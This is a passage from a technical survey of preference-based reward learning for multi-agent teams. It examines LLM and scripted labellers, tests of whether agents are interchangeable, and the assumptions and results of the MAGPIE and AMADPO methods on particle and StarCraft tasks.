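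Lin and colleagues fit a separate scoring function for each role, using 2,000 pairs of states per role. They consider one shared function adequate only when agents are interchangeable and have the same task. With labels from GPT-4o or either of two sizes of Llama 3.1, the agents reached the best possible return within 210,000 training steps. Agents trained on the task's default reward tended to fall well short. Agents learned slightly faster with GPT-4o's labels than with a hand-written rule. The rule always sent the clearing agent to the blocking rubble first, even when the agent was passing the harmless piece and could have avoided a trip back by clearing it then.

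This is encouraging evidence that a language model can apply different standards to different roles, though it comes from a small grid world with three training runs per method. The researchers also wrote much of the standard into the prompt, which specifies which rubble blocks which passage and that the healer should begin with the victims it can already reach. The model was never asked to compare the healer's performance with the clearing agent's, so the experiment did not test the exchange rate between the two roles.

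More evidence comes from research on debugging teams of language models, where a judge often has to decide which of several specialised agents caused a failure. The prompts show how much the judge needs to know. *CoLFA* (2026) prompts its judge to assess each action against that agent's own task and the information available at that step. The prompt in *VerifyMAS* (2026) includes a rule against blaming an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions. Both instructions are meant to prevent the mistakes that an observer of the phone factory might make.

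Judges are still far from reliable at this. Xu and Gao asked GPT-4.1 to name all the faulty agents in each of 600 multi-agent conversations from the Aegis benchmark. It named exactly the right set 20.7% of the time. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50.0%, while a program that blamed every agent scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the researchers tried no newer one on Aegis. On the text game, however, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 found the faulty step about as often as GPT-4.1 did, 57.2% of the time against 58.8%.

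Some of the apparent errors may be legitimate differences of opinion. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three screened experts marked the steps they thought caused failures in 289 recorded runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one analyst might expect the team to search the web first, while another thinks it fine to start by writing code. The paper concludes that several answers can be valid, and finds that language models recover the experts' range of answers fairly well if asked repeatedly. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also notes that human annotators often agree little about such failures.

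These disagreements are about the standard for an agent's role, meaning what the agent ought to have done. To rank agents by role, a labeller needs both that standard and the exchange rate. If only one labeller ranks the agents, and only once, the reward model is trained on that labeller's contestable choice of standard as if it were a fact about the agents.

One precaution is to limit how much such judgements count. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train pairs of language models in which one thinks about a mathematical problem and the other solves it. In one of their two methods, the models evaluate themselves and each other, but the correctness of the final answer still counts most. Explicit credit often helped, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

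Psychologists have studied how people judge teammates in different positions. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) described a losing team of four to students and asked how much blame each player deserved. The team needed players C and D and at least one of A and B to succeed, so B could cover for A, but nobody could cover for C or D. In the second experiment, with 61 students, all the players had the same task, which was to click on a moving dot.

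Player A failed in every version of the story. When all four players failed, the students gave A an average blame rating of 5.75 on a scale from 0 to 10. This fell to 3.69 when B had succeeded, and rose to 6.95 when C and D had succeeded and A's success would therefore have won the game. When everyone failed, the students blamed C and D more than A and B. An earlier experiment with 83 students and a different story gave the same broad pattern, but it did not include a version in which both C and D succeeded.

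A scoring function that receives only a player's own behaviour cannot fit these answers. It would have to give A the same score every time, and give all four players equal scores when they all failed at the same task. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, attribute such judgements to two considerations: whether an agent made a difference to the outcome, and how important its position seemed before anyone acted.

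The students weren't necessarily wrong, since C's failure alone loses the game and A's does not. But C did not choose its position and played no worse than A. A labeller judging players "for their role" would have to ignore how much depended on each position and consider only how well the player filled it. Zultan and colleagues asked about blame in general, so we don't know whether the students could have done this if asked.

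## Checking whether agents are interchangeable

Before ranking two agents, a researcher can check whether the homogeneity assumption roughly holds for them. One check requires only a description of the task, while the others require a simulator or extra labels.

### Comparing the specifications

In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues define five ways two agents can differ. Two of these have "transition" in their names, which refers to the step from one state of the environment to the next.

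| Type of heterogeneity | Two agents differ in this way if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | They have different observation spaces, or receive different observations in some state of the environment | The attacker observes enemies, and the medic observes a teammate's health |
| Response transition | They have different kinds of individual state, or the same situation and joint action would change their own states differently | One boat has a lower top speed |
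| Effect transition | They have different kinds of individual state or different actions, or the same action in the same state would change the rest of the environment differently | One robot shifts a heavy box and another cannot |
| Objective | Their reward functions differ for some state and joint action | One courier earns points for speed and another for intact goods |
| Policy | They have different observation or action spaces, or respond to some observation with different action probabilities | One medic heals the nearest teammate, and an identical medic heals the worst hurt |

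These definitions are too strict to serve as a test. Taken literally, they classify two identical drones as heterogeneous if the drones are in different places and so receive different observations. A more useful test is whether the drones would swap observations if they swapped places.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, define interchangeable agents along these lines. The agents must have the same possible actions and the same kind of individual state, such as a position and a speed. Let $s$ list the agents' individual states, $a$ their actions and $R$ their rewards, and let $M$ be any reordering of the agents. In the simpler notation of *MASkillBlender* (2026), a method for teams of humanoid robots, the environment must satisfy

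$$P(Ms' \mid Ms, Ma) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(Ms, Ma) = M\,R(s, a).$$

Two agents are interchangeable only if swapping their states and actions also swaps their next states, rewards and observations, and leaves the rest of the next state $s'$ unchanged. A researcher with a simulator can test this by pausing a run, swapping the two agents' states and chosen actions, and advancing one step.

Two medics with the same equipment pass the interchangeability check. The attacker and the medic fail it immediately because the medic cannot shoot. Yet the attacker and the medic share a reward, so a shared reward is not evidence that two agents have similar roles.

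Two agents can be interchangeable even if their policies differ, and the purpose of ranking them is to compare those policies. If two otherwise identical medics always acted alike, a labeller's ranking would give neither of them anything to learn from.

### Measuring how far two agents differ

Hu and colleagues also measure the size of each difference. Let $F_i(\cdot \mid x)$ be the distribution of outcomes for agent $i$ in situation $x$. For policy heterogeneity, $x$ is an observation and the outcome is an action. For response transition heterogeneity, $x$ is a state with a joint action, and the outcome is the agent's own next state. The heterogeneity distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

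$$d_{ij}^F = \int D\big[F_i(\cdot \mid x),\, F_j(\cdot \mid x)\big]\; p(x)\, dx,$$

where $D$ is the gap between the two distributions and $p(x)$ is how often the situation occurs. For $D$ they use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose two boats have top speeds of 2 and 3 metres per second and are otherwise identical. After a second at full throttle, their positions differ by 1 metre, and at lower speeds they don't differ. If the boats are at full throttle in 40% of the recorded situations, the average distance is 0.4 metres. If they are never at full throttle in the recordings, the average distance is 0, even though their top speeds still differ.

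Such a direct calculation is rarely possible in real environments. Hu and colleagues collect situations from the agents' training runs and train a neural network, a conditional variational autoencoder, to compress each agent's response to a situation into a bell-shaped distribution over a few numbers. They then average the Wasserstein distance between two agents' distributions over the sampled situations. The network can learn from recordings even if nobody knows the environment's equations. In that case, identical agents get a small distance instead of exactly zero, so a researcher needs a pair known to be alike for comparison.

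Their case study has two groups of two agents that move to landmarks. In each of four versions of the task, the groups differ in one respect: the order in which their observations are shuffled, their top speed, whether they attract or repel nearby objects, or which landmarks they should reach. Two further versions combine several differences. The distances correctly identified each type of difference. A combined measure of an agent's next state, next observation and reward gave much smaller distances within groups than between them, and the gap between groups grew with the number of differences.

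The version with shuffled observations shows that a difference between agents may matter to the reward model but not to the labeller. A person watching the agents move could rank them easily, but a shared scoring function that takes their raw observations as input might treat one agent's speed as another's position.

The StarCraft results are less consistent. On two harder maps with mixed teams, the distances between agents closely matched their unit types. On two easier maps they often did not, and on one of these, MMM, the agents' policies became more similar. The MMM team has nine shooters and a medical unit, so a small distance does not make the medical unit interchangeable with a marine. On maps with only one type of unit, differences emerged during training as the units divided up the work. Hu and colleagues conclude that heterogeneity depends on the agents' interactions as well as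 their abilities. For ranking agents, the specification should therefore take precedence over a small measured distance. A large distance between agents of the same type is a reason to examine what they are doing.

Earlier measures compare only policies. *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) gives two agents the same observations, taken from recorded runs, and calculates the Wasserstein distance between their action distributions. It avoids the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence because that measure can become very large simply when the agents act less randomly. For two bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$ and means 0.1 apart, the divergence is $0.1^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 50 when $\sigma$ is 0.01 and 5,000 when $\sigma$ is 0.001. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 in both cases.

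Their method requires all the agents to have the same observation and action spaces, which excludes the attacker and the medic. It also averages the distances over all pairs to get one number for the team. In a team of ten with one odd agent, only 9 of the 45 pairs include that agent. If those pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.2. The distances for individual pairs are more useful for deciding which agents to rank against each other.

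### Exchanging two agents' policies

A swap test measures how much a difference between agents affects the team's return. The example here is hypothetical, including its numbers. A researcher runs a trained team for a few hundred episodes and records the average team return. The researcher then swaps two agents' policies and repeats the runs from the same starting situations.

Suppose the average return is 10.0 before the exchange and 9.8 after it, with a standard error of 0.3 for the difference. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 0.4. If a loss of 0.5 would matter, the researcher needs more episodes to rule it out, and four times as many would halve the standard error. If the return instead falls to 4.1, the drop is almost 20 standard errors, and the two agents are clearly not interchangeable.

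The test is impossible for some pairs, such as the speaker and the listener from the earlier example, because one agent's policy cannot read the other's observations or produce its actions. Their specifications already show that these agents are not interchangeable.

A labeller may still be able to compare the agents despite a large drop. In Hu and colleagues' version with shuffled observations, a transplanted policy would receive its inputs in the wrong order and probably fail, even though both agents have the same job. Putting the observations in the right order before the test would remove this problem.

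A small drop can also be misleading. If the attacker can win the battle alone, swapping the policies of two medics leaves the return at 10.0, even if those policies are very different. The test is informative only in situations where the agents' behaviour affects the result.

Swapping two agents' policies also cannot show that they have the same job, because the agents swap jobs too. If one of two identical drones scouts while the other guards the base, swapping their policies makes each do the other's job. The team does as well as before, but a labeller who ranks the two drones is still comparing scouting with guarding.

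### Identical agents with different jobs

Agents with the same design sometimes have to behave differently. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, cite reports of self-driving cars from the same company that blocked one another at narrow junctions and in car parks. In their example, two cars meet in a narrow corridor, and one must pull into a waiting lane while the other passes. It doesn't matter which car waits, but if both run the same deterministic program in a symmetric situation, they make the same choice and stay stuck. Two identical robots that start in the same place and need separate charging bays have the same problem.

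*Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Feng and colleagues, 2022) includes a game whose payoffs fit the corridor. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, which we can read as waiting or going. The team earns 0 if both wait, 2 if exactly one goes and −1 if both go.

Suppose a labeller watches one car wait and the other go, and ranks the car that went higher because it made visible progress, even though waiting was equally necessary. If the cars share a scoring function, both then learn to go, and the return falls from 2 to −1.

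The swap test would miss this, since the team earns 2 whichever car waits. A copy test, also constructed, would catch it. The researcher gives both agents the higher-ranked agent's policy and reruns the team. Both cars then go, and the return is −1. The copy test is closer to what rankings do in training, because a shared scoring function pushes the lower-ranked agent to act like the higher-ranked one. Two medics with the same good policy would probably pass, since each would heal whichever teammate it found wounded.

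Separate policies don't solve the problem on their own. Suppose each car currently waits 80% of the time and works out its best response to the other's current policy. Going earns $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1.4$ on average, while waiting earns $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, so the best response is to go. If both cars switch at once, they both go and earn −1. Kuba and colleagues prove that this happens whenever both agents wait more than 60% of the time.

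Roles may also change from one run to the next. Qi and colleagues propose a strategy that keeps both options open and settles on one as the other agent's behaviour becomes clear. Two agents using this strategy can end up in different roles, and which agent gets which role depends on how the encounter unfolds. Grouping agents by their hardware or program would miss these roles, so a researcher has to look at what each agent did in that run.

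### The cost of one shared policy

In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove that forcing identical policies on a team can drastically reduce its reward. In their game, an even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1 once. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or if the halves do the reverse. Every other combination earns 0.

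Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. If they must share one policy, each of them chooses 0 with the same probability $\theta$, independently of the others. Each rewarded combination needs $n/2$ zeros and $n/2$ ones, so the expected return is

$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}.$$

This is largest when $\theta(1-\theta)$ is largest, at $\theta = 1/2$. The ratio of the best return with a shared policy to the best return without that restriction is therefore

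$$\frac{J^*_{\text{share}}}{J^*} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

Under the best shared policy, two agents keep half the return, four keep an eighth, ten keep 1/512, and twenty keep less than two millionths. The 2022 paper on mirror learning repeats this result under the name "Trap of Homogeneity". Chen, Li and Zhang describe the game with only one rewarded combination. In that version the best shared policy would earn $1/2^n$, half the figure they give.

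The proposition concerns shared policies, but a shared scoring function has a related weakness. All the agents in the game observe the same state, so the function gives the same score $x$ to any agent that chooses 0 and the same score $y$ to any agent that chooses 1. A rewarded combination scores $\frac{n}{2}(x + y)$ in total. This is never more than $n \max(x, y)$, the total when every agent makes the higher-scoring choice. So no set of rankings can make such a function score a winning combination above all the losing ones. A function that also takes the other agents' behaviour as input, like Kim and colleagues' reward model for boats, could score them this way.

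Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the game is an extreme case. Its agents cannot tell themselves apart. If each agent observes its own identifying number, a single policy can assign 0 to the first half and 1 to the rest, and so perform as well as separate policies. Zhong and colleagues agree that identity information helps, but report that agents with different abilities and goals still interfere with one another's learning when they share a policy.

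Chen and colleagues go further and argue that interchangeable agents can share a policy without loss, provided each observes the whole situation from its own point of view. Their example is a team that spreads out to cover several landmarks. Agents in different places observe different things, so the same policy can send them to different landmarks.

But their theorem seems to need one more condition. The two-agent version of Kuba and colleagues' game meets the stated requirements, since swapping the agents changes nothing, yet the best shared policy earns half of what separate policies earn. The missing condition is probably that two agents must never be in the same individual state, because if they were, nothing in their observations could lead them to act differently.

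Experiments suggest that sharing a policy does hurt performance, but less dramatically. In 2021, Kuba and colleagues tested their own training method with and without shared policies on two simulated robot tasks, one with two agents and one with six. Sharing led to worse final policies, and the loss was greater with six agents. The shared version still beat MAPPO, a standard method. Two tasks are too few to establish how the loss grows with team size.

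### Auditing the labels

Even if two agents pass these checks, the labeller may be judging the role instead of the behaviour. An overall win rate can't distinguish between the two. If a medic loses 95% of its comparisons with the attacker, the labeller may be biased against medics, or the medic may be performing its role badly.

An audit therefore needs a good medic and a poor one. The poor one could run a policy saved early in training, or the good policy with half its actions replaced by random ones. The researcher confirms that the team gets more reward with the good medic when every other agent's policy is unchanged. The labeller then ranks each medic against the same attacker in, say, 200 recordings, without being told which policy the medic is running.

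If the medic loses 95% of comparisons in both sets, the labels measure its role. If it loses 60% when it is good and 90% when it is poor, they also reflect its behaviour. With 200 labels in each set and loss rates around 95%, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the audit could miss a small effect. The researcher would need nearly 600 labels in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the earlier example of lopsided rankings (4.7% versus 1.8% of comparisons won).

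Another audit takes less work because it uses existing labels. The researcher fits one model that predicts the winner from the two agents' roles alone and another that also uses their behaviour, then tests both on labels held back from the fitting. If both are right 95% of the time, including behaviour did not improve the second model's accuracy. It might still improve a better model's accuracy, so this audit is weaker than one that uses policies of known quality.

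When a language model labels written descriptions, the researcher can also swap the role names without changing the actions. If the preference follows the name "attacker", the name is influencing the labels. This test would not detect a bias toward gunfire, because the gunfire stays in the description.

An audit should check that an agent wins more comparisons with the policy that earns the team more, as well as how much its win rate changes between policies. The armed medic from the earlier example wins more comparisons when it fires than when it heals, although firing halves the team return. An audit that looked only for a change in the win rate would pass these labels.

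## Comparing each agent only with itself

A labeller who compares two recordings of the same medic never has to weigh healing against shooting. If the labeller undervalues medics by a fixed amount, both scores drop equally and the difference between them stays the same. The researcher also doesn't need to check whether two agents are interchangeable, because no label compares two agents.

Same-agent labels have a different weakness. Training on them improves the medic by the labeller's standard, which helps the team only if that standard matches the team return. This affects both main methods that use such labels, MAGPIE by Mu and colleagues and AMADPO (Agent-aware Multi-Agent Direct Preference Optimization) by Kou and colleagues.

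### MAGPIE's labellers and reward models

MAGPIE gives every agent its own labeller, which may be a person or a script. The labeller for agent $i$ receives two segments of equal length, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and records which one shows agent $i$ performing better, or that neither does. The segments contain the state of the environment and all agents' actions, so the labeller can take the teammates' behaviour into account without judging it.

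Each agent also has its own reward model, $\hat r^i(s, A)$, whose inputs are the full state and the joint action. A segment's score for agent $i$ is the discounted sum $\hat R^i(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \hat r^i(s_t, A_t)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ^i \sigma^0) = \sigma\big(\hat R^i(\sigma^1) - \hat R^i(\sigma^0)\big),$$

where the $\sigma$ in front of the bracket is the logistic function.

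The loss for agent $i$ has two parts,

$$L^i = L^i_{\text{pref}} + \lambda L^i_{\text{reg}}.$$

$L^i_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual penalty, $-\log P$, averaged over the agent's labels. $L^i_{\text{reg}}$ applies when the agent's preferred segment has a lower total score across all agents than the rejected one. If the listener's labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ but the total is 5 for $\sigma^0$ and 3 for $\sigma^1$, the penalty is 2. With $\lambda = 0.02$, as in the experiments, this adds 0.04 to the loss. The extra term encourages agreement between each agent's labels and the sum of the learned scores. It cannot make that sum agree with the true team return, which MAGPIE never observes.

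Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agents act, and the program stores what happened. It uses the sum of the learned scores as the team's reward.
2. Every 500 iterations, the program draws 300 pairs of segments per agent from the stored experience and collects that agent's labels.
3. Each reward model trains on its own agent's labels, and the program recalculates the stored rewards with the new models.
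4. QMIX updates the policies. This standard method learns a value estimate for each agent and combines them so that the team's estimate never falls when one agent's estimate rises.

A team of three needs 900 labels per round. At five seconds per label, three people working in parallel would each spend 25 minutes on a round, and the rounds continue throughout training. Mu and colleagues used scripts instead of human labelers.

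### What Theorem 1 assumes

Mu and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers a simpler procedure than this training loop. The procedure starts with any set of policies and considers one agent at a time. For each alternative policy the agent could adopt, the procedure records one segment with the old policy and one with the new, while the other agents' policies stay fixed. If the agent's labeller prefers the new segment, the agent switches. The procedure stops when no labeller approves any change.

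According to the theorem, the final policies form a Nash equilibrium if there are finitely many states and actions and the segments are infinitely long. In that case, no agent could raise the team return by changing only its own policy.

Three of the theorem's four assumptions are fairly ordinary. Each labeller has consistent preferences and is available for any pair of segments, and the task has a true team reward that cannot grow without limit. Assumption 4 is much stronger. Let $\pi$ be the current policies and $\pi'$ the same policies with only agent $i$'s changed, and let $J$ be the expected team return. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are segments recorded under $\pi$ and $\pi'$, then

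$$\sigma' \succ^i \sigma \iff J(\pi') > J(\pi).$$

The labeller approves a change exactly when it helps the team.

Every approved change raises the team return, so the procedure can never revisit an earlier set of policies. There are only finitely many sets, so it must stop. At that point the labellers have rejected every change by a single agent, and by Assumption 4 none of those changes would have raised the team return.

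Under Assumption 4, then, the labeller has already solved the hard part of credit assignment. Such a labeller could reach the same verdict by comparing the two recordings at team level, since only one agent's policy differs. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer same-agent labels to team-level ones. Their practical appeal is that someone who knows a role well may find it easier to judge than the whole team's play, but that is a claim about people, which the theorem does not address.

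Luck alone can violate the assumption. Suppose a new medic policy raises the team's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and the labeller compares the results of one skirmish under each policy. The new policy wins and the old one loses in 30% of cases, and the results are the same in half. In the remaining 20%, the old policy wins and the new one loses, so the labeller prefers the worse policy. Assumption 4 doesn't allow for this, because it ties the labeller's preference between a single pair of segments to the *expected* return.

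Mu and colleagues' own labelling rules can also violate the assumption. The listener's rule rewards it for following the signal, even a wrong one. This is fair to the listener, but when the signal is wrong, following it more precisely may take the listener farther from the target. A rule that suits the role can therefore favour behaviour that lowers the team return. In this task the conflict disappears once the speaker learns to signal correctly, which the speaker's own rule rewards regardless of what the listener does.

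The phone factory has no such guarantee. The mounting agent's rule rewards its own efficiency and the line's finished phones, but its overflow penalties, as Mu and colleagues describe them, extend only as far as the assembly stage. The mounting agent might speed up while its own buffer still has room, and the assembly agent might pass the extra items on to a testing buffer that is already full. If two more phones overflow there at each step, the team loses 2 points per step, but the mounting agent's labeller could well approve the change.

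Nor do the experiments use segments anywhere near as long as the theorem requires. A corollary to Theorem 1 gives a sufficient finite length,

$$H \geq \log_\gamma \frac{\delta(1-\gamma)}{2 r_{\max}},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference in return between two segments and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward at one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta$ and $r_{\max}$ both equal to 1, this comes to 528 steps. The experiments used segments of 3 to 20 steps, and a whole episode in the phone factory lasts only 250.

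Trying every alternative policy is also impractical. An agent with ten possible observations and three actions has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ policies that always choose the same action for the same observation. Mu and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present Theorem 1 as a proof of what is possible in principle. They support the actual training loop with other theorems about the sum of the learned scores, but these theorems still require Assumption 4 and add further assumptions.

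### A stable but poor outcome

Even if all the assumptions hold, a Nash equilibrium may be far from the best the team can do. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns the following reward:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0 | 1 |

If both choose B, the team earns 1. If either agent alone switches to A, the team earns 0, so each agent's labeller rightly rejects the switch. The procedure therefore stops at a tenth of the best possible return. (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium, just as (A, A) is, so Theorem 1 holds.

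The result can depend on which agent the procedure considers first. Suppose agent 1 starts with A and agent 2 with B, which earns the team 0. If agent 1 goes first, its labeller approves a switch to B, which raises the reward to 1, and the team is stuck there. If agent 2 goes first, it switches to A and the team earns 10.

A single team-level comparison would show that (A, A) is better than (B, B). Same-agent labels don't show this when each label concerns a change by only one agent, because the team can move from (B, B) to (A, A) without a loss only if both agents change at once.

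In practice the trap may be easy to avoid. If agent 2 chooses A with probability $q$, agent 1 earns $10q$ on average from A and $1 - q$ from B, so A is better whenever $q$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. MAGPIE's agents begin training with completely random actions, so $q$ starts at 0.5 and both agents would learn to choose A. The risk is greater when training starts from policies that already favour B, as it might when a researcher fine-tunes an existing team.

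### How close MAGPIE came to the true reward

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on their simulated phone factory and on three small tasks from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a standard set. In Simple-Spread, three identical agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. Simple-Speaker-Listener is the signalling task described earlier. In Simple-Reference, two agents must each reach a particular landmark, and neither has all the information about where to go. The agents have clearly different jobs only in the speaker-listener task and the factory.

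The main comparison is with QMIX trained on the true reward. Since MAGPIE also trains its policies with QMIX, the two differ mainly in where the reward comes from. Over five training runs per task, MAGPIE's average returns came close to QMIX's on all four tasks. On Simple-Spread, MAGPIE learned a little more slowly and ended slightly lower, while on the speaker-listener task the two learning curves nearly coincided. Mu and colleagues report the returns only as curves, so the gaps are hard to measure precisely.

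The results also held up when Mu and colleagues varied the set-up. MAGPIE stayed close to QMIX on Simple-Spread with three to six agents, and different segment lengths led to similar final returns. Training took at most about 1% longer than with QMIX. Removing the extra penalty $L_{\text{reg}}$ made little difference on Simple-Spread, apart from some instability late in training. They explain that the penalty matters little because their labelling rules already take the team's objective into account, so agents' labels rarely conflict with it.

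The experiments don't show that MAGPIE removes the work of designing a reward. The hand-made rule for each role scores every segment, and the script prefers the segment with the higher score. Each rule is in effect a hand-written reward, which MAGPIE then has to reconstruct from comparisons. On Simple-Spread, the rule uses distances to the landmarks and a penalty for collisions, much like the true reward. Training QMIX directly on the hand-written scores would have shown how much of the result comes from the rules.

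The rules may even contain helpful information that the true reward lacks. With three landmarks and three signals, there are six codes in which each signal stands for a different landmark. All six work equally well if the speaker and listener use the same one, so agents trained on the true reward have to settle on a code by trial and error. Mu and colleagues' rules for the two roles specify the code in advance.

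### Rivals with random labels

MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from team-level labels. One is the Transformer-based method from *Decoding Global Preferences*, and the other fits a single reward model for the whole team. Mu and colleagues cite O-MAPL for the second method, although Bui and colleagues designed O-MAPL to work without a separate reward model.

The comparison covers only Simple-Spread and the phone factory. Mu and colleagues derived each team-level label from the individual agents' labels. When those conflicted, they gave the rival methods a random team-level label, to imitate a person overwhelmed by judging the whole team.

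This could have damaged a large share of the rivals' labels. If the labels for three agents were independent coin flips, all three would agree on only a quarter of the pairs. The rest would get random labels, half of them wrong. Real labels are probably correlated, which would reduce the damage, but Mu and colleagues don't report how often they conflicted. A script could instead have compared the two segments' true team rewards, as Kou and colleagues' script does. So MAGPIE's advantage may show only that good labels work better than partly random ones. It would take an experiment with people to find out whether they get confused in this way.

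Neither rival method ranks agents against each other, so the comparison doesn't test the homogeneity assumption. The phone factory would have been a convenient place to test it, because a ranking method with a shared scoring function could run there without modification. All three agents observe the same state and have the same three speed settings, but they differ in how fast they work at each setting and how much energy they use. If the ranking method did much worse than MAGPIE when both used labels from the same rules, that would be direct evidence for Mu and colleagues' objection.

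### AMADPO's two kinds of label

Mu and colleagues group AMADPO with methods that judge whole teams, although it also uses a same-agent label for every agent. Kou and colleagues presented AMADPO in May 2025, before the MAGPIE paper of August 2026.

Their StarCraft datasets deliberately include teams whose agents perform unevenly, which a team-level label misses. They trained policies of different quality and let a mixture of them control each team. In one example, a team has two stalkers and three zealots. In the first recording, medium-quality policies control one stalker and two zealots, while poor policies control the rest. In the second, the assignments are reversed. The team-level label ranks the first recording higher, but the same-agent labels rank the second higher for the stalker and the zealot that medium-quality policies control there.

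A preference predictor learns from both kinds of label. It gives each observation and action a score $\rho(o, a)$, and the probability that agent $i$ did better in $\sigma^0$ than in $\sigma^1$ is

$$P(\sigma^0_i \succ \sigma^1_i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w^0_t\, \rho(o^0_{t,i}, a^0_{t,i}) - \sum_t w^1_t\, \rho(o^1_{t,i}, a^1_{t,i})\Big),$$

where the weights $w_t$ let some time steps count for more than others. The loss combines these labels with the team-level ones in the weighted sum described earlier. Unlike MAGPIE, AMADPO uses one function $\rho$ for all the agents, although no label compares two of them.

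Once trained, the predictor supplies team-level labels for another 3,000 pairs of segments. The policies learn directly from these pairs, without a reward model. Let $d(\pi_i, \sigma_i)$ measure how far agent $i$'s policy is from its recorded behaviour, and let $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ be the preferred and rejected segments. The loss is

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\log \frac{e^{-D^+}}{e^{-D^+} + \lambda_p\, e^{-D^-}}, \qquad D^{\pm} = \sum_i \omega^{\pm}_i\, d(\pi_i, \sigma^{\pm}_i),$$

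where $\lambda_p$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Training moves the policies towards the preferred segment (a smaller $D^+$) and away from the rejected one (a larger $D^-$). The weight $\omega_i$ controls how much each agent's behaviour counts.

### Weights that compare the agents again

Kou and colleagues calculate these weights from the predictor's scores. If $\rho_i$ is agent $i$'s total score for the preferred segment,

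$$\omega^+_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\tau}},$$

where the "temperature" $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights depend on the scores. For two agents with $\tau = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for ranking one agent above the other. So AMADPO collects no cross-agent labels, but its weights still compare the agents with each other.

Suppose the attacker and the medic do their jobs equally well, but the predictor scores attackers 2 points higher than medics. The attacker's weight is $e^2/(e^2 + 1) = 0.88$, and the medic's is 0.12. The medic's good behaviour then has about a seventh as much influence on training as the attacker's.

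In the rejected segment, Kou and colleagues reverse the signs of the scores so that training pushes hardest against the worst agents. The medic gets 0.88 and the attacker 0.12. As a result, the medic learns little from recordings the team should imitate and a lot from recordings the team should avoid, even though the medic did nothing wrong.

The labels would not correct such an offset. A constant added to every medic score cancels when a medic is compared only with itself. It also cancels in a team-level comparison if the predictor averages the agents' scores, because the medic appears in both segments. The size of the offset would then depend on arbitrary factors such as the network's initial parameters. In its main experiments, AMADPO combines the scores with a Transformer, so the cancellation is not exact, but still no label directly compares a medic with an attacker.

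We don't know whether this happened in practice. Kou and colleagues plotted the weights for good and poor agents on MMM2, the map with a healing unit, but did not separate the weights by unit type. With the Transformer, the better agents mostly received larger weights, as intended. With two simpler networks, many poor agents received above-average weights.

Another of their tests is mildly reassuring. A harmful offset should do less damage at higher temperatures, since an offset of 2 gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02 when $\tau$ is 0.5, but 0.73 and 0.27 when $\tau$ is 2. But raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 2 on MMM2 did not improve the returns, which fell from 6.37 to 5.78 on the lower-quality dataset and stayed around 8.3 on the better one.

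### AMADPO on mixed StarCraft teams

Kou and colleagues compared AMADPO with ICQ, a method that learns from recordings and that had access to the true rewards. The table gives the average returns over five training runs on the four maps with mixed teams, with the spread the paper reports.

| Map | Dataset | AMADPO | ICQ with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | Low quality | 6.58 ± 0.47 | 6.37 ± 0.36 |
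| MMM2 | Medium quality | 9.54 ± 0.88 | 9.14 ± 0.32 |
| 1c3s5z | Low quality | 8.47 ± 0.93 | 7.88 ± 0.16 |
| 1c3s5z | Medium quality | 12.62 ± 0.26 | 17.7 ± 1.11 |
| 2s3z | Low quality | 9.07 ± 0.33 | 8.13 ± 0.61 |
| 2s3z | Medium quality | 13.04 ± 0.32 | 13.9 ± 0.78 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Low quality | 8.09 ± 0.99 | 7.74 ± 0.19 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Medium quality | 14.14 ± 0.47 | 13.89 ± 0.47 |

AMADPO scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, but most of the differences are small relative to the spread. Its worst result was with medium-quality data on 1c3s5z, where the team has nine units of three types and AMADPO earned about 5 points less than ICQ. CPL, another method that trains policies directly on preferences, also slightly outscored AMADPO on both 1c3s5z datasets. Across all twelve maps, AMADPO beat ICQ in 19 of 24 comparisons. ICQ is only one way of using true rewards, so this doesn't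 show that labels are better than true rewards.

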